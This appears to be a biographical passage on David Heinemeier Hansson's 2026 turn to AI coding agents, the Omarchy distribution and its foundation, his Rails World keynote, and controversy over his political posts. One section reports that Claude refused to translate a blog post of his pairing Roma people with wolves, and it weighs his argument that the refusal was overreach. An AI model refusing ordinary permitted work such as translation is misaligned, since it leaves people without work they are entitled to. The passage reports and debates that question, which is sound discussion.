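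Omarchy's newest major release, Quattro, includes AI agents by default, according to It's FOSS's *Omarchy Linux Just Got $8 Million From Tech's Biggest Names*. Hansson sees them as a way to achieve what he calls the malleable computer, which its owner can change at will. He wrote in April 2026 that open source had always promised this, but hardly anyone changed the programs they used because it was too hard.

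Suppose someone wants an open-source calendar program to show week numbers. The code is available, but until recently the user had to find the right part, understand the programming language, make the change and build a working copy. Most people would have asked the developers for the feature and waited. A coding agent can now do the work from a request in plain language, giving the user a private version, known as a fork, without needing the developers to agree to the change.

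This argument favours Linux over macOS and Windows, because Apple and Microsoft keep much of their desktop code closed. It applies less well to software that runs on someone else's servers. Customers cannot rewrite Basecamp for themselves, for example, although they can change their own copy of Fizzy. Users who alter a program also have to maintain their version. When the calendar's developers fix a security fault, the user has to add the fix to the altered copy. An agent can help with this, but it may make a mistake that a person who cannot read code will miss. People who never wanted to maintain software may still prefer to wait for the official feature.

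### The Omacom Foundation

Heinemeier Hansson says well over a hundred thousand people have adopted Omarchy. In September 2026 David Faugno, the chief executive of the password manager 1Password, told staff that it had become the second most-used Linux distribution among the company's customers. Faugno had a reason to mention its popularity, because he was defending a contribution to Omarchy's foundation that employees and customers had criticised over Heinemeier Hansson's political views. The ranking also covers only 1Password users, but it suggests that Omarchy has spread quickly and has users well beyond Heinemeier Hansson's own circle. In April 2026, 130 people came to Omacon, a gathering for Omarchy users in New York.

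Hansson set up the Omacom Foundation, a nonprofit, in August 2026 and is its president. It promotes Omarchy, holds its trademarks and pays for its infrastructure. It also offers multi-year sponsorships to Hyprland, Quickshell and mise, so that their developers do not have to spend time raising money, and pays artists a six-month stipend to work on themes and plugins.

The foundation opened with $8 million from eight founding patrons. *Omacom Foundation launches with $23.7 million* (DHH, 2026) lists twelve, each of whom promised $1 million. Hansson's website gives ten patrons and $10 million, which was correct for one week in late August, before the last two joined. The twelve include Hansson, Fried, Lütke, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, Patrick Collison of Stripe, Jack Dorsey of Block and Brendan Iribe, a co-founder of the virtual reality company Oculus who also races in IMSA.

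By mid-October 2026, pledges and donations had reached about $23.7 million, roughly half of it from the founding patrons. More than 800 small donors had given just over $120,000, about 0.5 per cent of the total. DHH called the total "a ridiculous sum of money" and said he meant to make it last. He wrote the first version of Rails alone, with no outside funding. His aim this time is much larger. He wants Linux to become a common choice on personal computers, which its supporters have predicted for decades.

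Some companies, including DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud, have promised the foundation $1 million a year for three years. Others are giving tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. The foundation therefore does not have $23.7 million in cash. OpenAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs joined as token patrons in September, and SpaceXSI pledged $1.5 million in tokens for its Grok models in October. It's FOSS suggested that a system built around AI agents would appeal to a company like Dell, which sells AI hardware, though none of the first eight patrons had said publicly that this influenced them.

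Omarchy can use the tokens directly. The model marketplace OpenRouter gave $150,000 worth, which the Omacom Foundation (2026) said would power the agents that build, test and maintain the system, including fixing bugs and reviewing submitted changes.

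## Public writing and his change of mind about AI and programming

Hansson has argued in public for as long as Rails has existed. In the framework's early years, he wrote about programming and answered critics on his blog, Loud Thinking. On Signal v. Noise, the 37signals blog, he wrote mostly about running a software company. He now publishes essays on HEY World, uses X for shorter remarks and quarrels, and regularly talks about work at 37signals on the REWORK podcast. His HEY World essays cover all his interests, which in the summer of 2026 included Dell laptops, coding agents, nuclear power, wolves and immigration.

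### From autocomplete to agents

In May 2025 many programmers were taking up vibe coding, in which a person describes a program to an AI and accepts the code more or less unread. In *Coding should be a vibe!*, Hansson (2025) attributed its appeal partly to bad tools. He argued that people stuck with cumbersome languages wanted to escape from code, and that AI only hid the problem. Ruby had already made writing code a pleasure for him. He used language models all day to look things up and ask stupid questions, but he would "retire before permanently handing it the keyboard". He had turned down management for most of his career and did not want to become "a project manager for a murder of AI crows". He conceded that writing code might one day seem as quaint as keeping horses for transport. That summer he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the joy of programming lay in typing the code himself.

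By January 2026 he had changed his mind about part of this. In *Promoting AI agents*, Hansson (2026) explained that he had never liked autocomplete, which finished his sentences while he was still thinking. A coding agent took a whole task, ran commands, searched the documentation, tested its own work and gave him the result to review. He now thought agents could do production work. Others boasted that agents wrote 90% of their code, but he was "nowhere close" to that if he kept to his standards.

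He was even less enthusiastic about AI on a podcast that month. According to Slashdot's *Ruby on Rails Creator Says AI Coding Tools Still Can't Match Most*, he said it wrote worse code than most junior programmers he had worked with, and compared it to a flickering light bulb. People had written 95% of the code for Fizzy.

*Clankers with claws* (Hansson, 2026) describes how he set up OpenClaw in February. The software gives a model long-term memory and lets it keep working between conversations. He gave the agent, which he named Kef, its own virtual machine, isolated from his data and logins, and noted that people who gave it access to everything were ignoring repeated warnings. He asked Kef to sign up for Fizzy. It needed an email address, so he sent it to HEY, where it got one on the first attempt. Kef then joined Fizzy, made a board with five business ideas and accepted an invitation to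 Basecamp, all through the same pages that people use.

In March, 37signals formally opened Basecamp to agents, so customers could bring their own. The company had spent eighteen months trying out its own AI features, but Hansson wrote that it had held them back because it was hard to make anything good enough. In February he had bet that special connections for agents were a temporary crutch, because agents would soon manage with ordinary web pages. By September he was asking every software company for one kind of special connection, a command-line interface, which an agent operates by typing commands. *Rails World 2026 DHHキーノートの日本語要約* (komagata, 2026), a Japanese summary of his conference talk that month, includes his example of looking for an old email when he had forgotten the sender, the company and the year. His agent found it from two clues, sneakers and a podcast.

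By April he was having an agent write the first draft, then reviewing it and changing it where necessary, he said in an interview transcribed on StationLM. He also thought the profession might have reached "peak programmer", because the same work would now need fewer people. In June he told Russell that taking AI seriously had become a professional obligation.

Hansson gave his longest explanation in August, on his second visit to the Lex Fridman Podcast. He dated his change of mind to 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. He tried it two days later and found its code uncannily close to what he would have written. In early spring, agents began to divide jobs among sub-agents, which cut some tasks to a fifth or a tenth of the time, but he still had to steer them and check the results. With that summer's models, he could describe a problem, or only a vague idea, and let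 the agent choose the approach. He compared this to satellite navigation, which drivers once had to watch in case it sent them into the harbour.

His work on Omarchy convinced him completely. In the last two months before the Quattro release, agents wrote all of its new code. Hansson reviewed the overall design and read the critical parts line by line, but left much of the interface code unread.

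Hansson told Fridman that only the tools had changed, not his opinions. His opinion of autocomplete did stay the same, but in 2025 he had called writing Ruby the most enjoyable part of his job and the part he did not want AI to take. A year later he was delighted to have given it up. The change was also slower than he remembered. Six weeks after the supposed turning point, he was still writing most of his code by hand.

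Basecamp 5 went less smoothly than Omarchy. In February, 37signals let its designers build features with agents. Each change looked defensible by itself, but together they wrecked the software's structure, and people had to repair it by hand. In August, Hansson concluded that using agents on a large existing program had required a programmer's judgement, though he added that things had improved since. According to FastTube's *DHHが語る「手書きコードの終わり」とエージェント時代のRails* (2026), by September he thought the company had been wrong to return the work to its programmers, because a newer model would probably have made the original plan work. He may be right, but nobody had tried the original plan with a newer model.

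Fridman asked why established products such as Photoshop were not improving faster. Hansson answered that large companies spend most of their effort on getting people to agree, and that they lack ideas and taste more than they lack programmers. The biggest gains come when one person works directly with the agents, as Hansson can on Omarchy because he can decide for himself what goes into it. By his argument, a company with three layers of approval should expect much smaller gains.

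### The Rails World keynote

Rails World, the Rails Foundation's annual conference, took place in Austin on 23 and 24 September 2026. Hansson spent most of his opening keynote on AI agents and Omarchy, although the Ruby on Rails programme had listed it as a talk on what was new in the framework and where it was heading.

Hansson compared programmers to portrait painters. A painted portrait could take months, but in 1900 Kodak's Brownie camera made pictures affordable for ordinary people. In Coelho's retelling in *Be Q, Not James Bond*, the painters remained but stopped competing with the camera and turned to something else.

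Hansson said that people at 37signals now wrote code by hand only in exceptional cases. When an agent fails, someone may step in, but the company then looks for the reason and fixes its process. In 2025 Hansson had said he would retire before handing over the keyboard. He now announced, "I have retired from being a professional programmer." He still produces software every day, but he now calls himself a maker. He also said that English was a better programming language than Ruby.

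His main example was HEY, which he said had been a web application because a small team could not maintain a separate program for every kind of device. With agents, 37signals is building six native apps, each written for one system, such as Windows. The agents are also rewriting the server software in Rust, a fast language that Hansson finds hideous. He does not read the Rust code but judges it from outside, as a business owner judges a hired team's work.

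Hansson said the new server needs 99% less processor time and 95% less memory, according to *DHH, AI, and the Future of Rails* (Tagwerker, 2026). The old server also had to produce HEY's web pages, which the new one can skip because the native apps draw their own screens, so the figures do not compare Ruby with Rust on equal work. FastTube reports that 37signals had started on the apps only about a week earlier, so the figures probably describe an early version that had no customers yet. Hansson also gave a rough estimate that a single Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, might handle HEY's busiest periods.

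Norman reports in *What About Rails?* that Hansson said he had produced 150,000 lines of code in August, five times his yearly average of about 30,000 before AI. Hansson admitted that much of it was verbose Rust and that line counts are a poor measure. Ruby's share of his work is more telling, as it fell from about half over two decades to only 3% of what he wrote in 2026. Norman's post is dated 21 September, two days before the keynote it quotes, so the post's date must be wrong.

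Hansson said the web was still the right choice for services like Basecamp, where a client invited to one project will not want to install anything. He also argued that Rails's convention over configuration saves tokens when an agent writes the code. The next day, on stage with Matsumoto, he said he would keep starting new web applications in Rails.

### Objections, replies and a forecast

Many programmers accepted Hansson's main claim. Morgan (2026), in *It's Over*, agreed that writing code by hand was finished and said he had realised this in the summer of 2025. Croll (2026), in *Look at all the things he's not doing*, thought Hansson was right about the direction but vague about how to get there. Tarkhanov (2026), in *Living in the Weimar era of Ruby*, thought Hansson sounded jaded and took him to be telling Rails users that he no longer cared about Rails and that they shouldn't either.

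Norman asked who would now decide where Rails was going. For twenty years Hansson had recommended it as the way for a small team to build an ambitious product, and now he was taking one of his best-known products off it. Norman also saw a contradiction in justifying six native apps by the importance of design while calling for command-line interfaces, which meant expecting customers to send agents that never look at the design. He doubted that other companies could copy 37signals, because its products are simple and it had rewritten them from scratch even before AI.

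Norman's example of a simple product was Fizzy. HEY is harder because a mail server has to handle many odd cases. But 37signals already has a working version to check the new one against, which most new software lacks.

Tagwerker objected to leaving code unread. His company has spent more than 60,000 hours upgrading Rails applications, much of it on code that nobody on the client's current team remembers writing. He argued that if nobody reads what agents write, they will produce more of this code, faster. He wants someone who understands the system to be there when it breaks, and would rather that person read Ruby than Rust. He also saw little need for Rust's speed in most Rails applications. Hansson had partly conceded this on stage with Matsumoto, when he said that most Rails applications would fit on a Raspberry Pi.

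Two days after the keynote, Hansson wrote on X that Rust was only a stage and that agents would soon write assembler, which is much closer to the machine. intertwingly's *Pencils Down, Notation Up* (2026) gives a reason to keep a readable version as well. It describes compiling Campfire, the 37signals chat program, from Rails into C, a lower-level language. The Rails code was about 60,000 tokens, few enough for an agent to take in at once, and the C was about 4 million. The word `boosts`, from one Campfire feature, appears on 20 lines of the Rails code and 1,220 lines of the C. The totals exaggerate the difference, because only the C includes the framework, but the `boosts` lines all come from Campfire itself. An agent changing that feature would have far more code to find and keep consistent in C, even if no person ever read it.

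Hansson returned to the subject in three posts in October. On the 5th, he complained of endless "dooming" about AI, the climate and inequality, when most material measures of human life had never been better. The next day he defended the end of hand-coding, writing that it no longer made economic sense for people to type out lines of Ruby, Rust or C++. On the 7th he argued that progress depends on making jobs redundant. About 90% of Americans worked in farming in the 18th century and about 1% do now, and the jobs of switchboard operators and most typists have gone too.

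The farming example covers more than two centuries, whereas Hansson expected programming to change within months. The example is little comfort to a programmer who has to find other work next year. The argument from cost also does not settle Tagwerker's objection, because he worried about the cost of repairing code later.

In the keynote, Hansson forecast that by the end of 2026 the change would reach "virtually all domains, virtually all programmers, virtually all companies". He had opened the talk by saying that nobody knew where this would end and that predictions were out of date within twenty minutes. As of early December, the best evidence for the forecast was a show of hands during the talk. Only about five of the 1,200 people in the room still wrote a substantial amount of code by hand each week. Rails developers tend to adopt new tools early, as Croll pointed out, so this is weak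 evidence about people who program cars or power stations. The forecast looks close to right for the kind of web development Hansson knows, but too sweeping for everyone else.

### A refused translation

Hansson's main statement on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, came out of a dispute over a translation. In July 2026 a reader in Italy told him that Anthropic's Claude had refused to translate one of his blog posts. Hansson tried it himself, and Claude refused again. It replied that the post was dehumanising because it placed Roma people alongside wolves, "with shooting and deportation as parallel solutions", and offered to translate other posts. Hansson (2026), in *I'm sorry, Dave*, does not name the post, but his references to wolves, dead sheep and Roma migrants in Copenhagen match *Wolves, sheep, and gypsies*, published on 21 July.

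Hansson argued that translating a text is not endorsing it, and asked what would happen if Microsoft Word refused to right-align paragraphs it disagreed with. He wrote that Anthropic had built its brand around safety, so people should ask "Safety from what? Alignment with whom?" He then asked Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, what happened in China in 1989, and it described troops firing on protesters at Tiananmen Square. He concluded that people need strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that no company can impose its politics on them.

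Hansson has a good case on translation, because people often need to read things they find offensive. An Italian critic of the post would have needed the translation as much as an admirer. His comparison with Kimi is weaker, because he asked one model to reproduce a polemic and the other to state a historical fact. He acknowledged that either model might answer differently another time. The post is about who decides what a model will refuse, which is only one part of alignment. When Fridman asked the following month whether AI excited or terrified him, Hansson said he felt only joy and that any existential threat was a purely intellectual matter for him.

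### Political posts and their consequences

Hansson's political writing had been causing him professional trouble since September 2025, when he wrote that he would no longer want to live in London, chiefly because it was no longer full of native Britons. He put them at about a third of the population. Critics took "native" to mean white. The 2021 census supports their reading, since about 37% of Londoners described themselves as white British, while about 59% were born in the United Kingdom. Hansson's figure therefore leaves out many people who have lived in Britain all their lives.

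A petition called on the Rails core team to break with him and continue the framework under another name. He kept his position, and a year later he opened Rails World. Other developers created Mosscap, a fork of Rails. Norman writes that they split off for political reasons but also argue that Rails is finished and needs only maintenance. Hansson spent only a few minutes of his keynote on Rails and did little to rebut that argument.

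He defended the post on wolves and Roma as expressing "mainstream concerns of millions of Europeans", and wrote that reasonable people could disagree about what a functioning society requires. Claude's reply had objected to pairing an ethnic group with wolves, and his defense does not address that objection, though many Europeans do share his concerns about migration.

Some consequences have been commercial. Duke University Libraries dropped Basecamp. The Verge reported in September 2026 that 1Password's disputed contribution to the Omacom Foundation was $300,000. Customers who object to Hansson's politics can switch project-management services fairly easily, but it is harder for a company to move a product off Rails. Norman wrote that he would love to stop paying attention to Hansson, but that he builds applications with Rails, so what Hansson does affects him and his clients.
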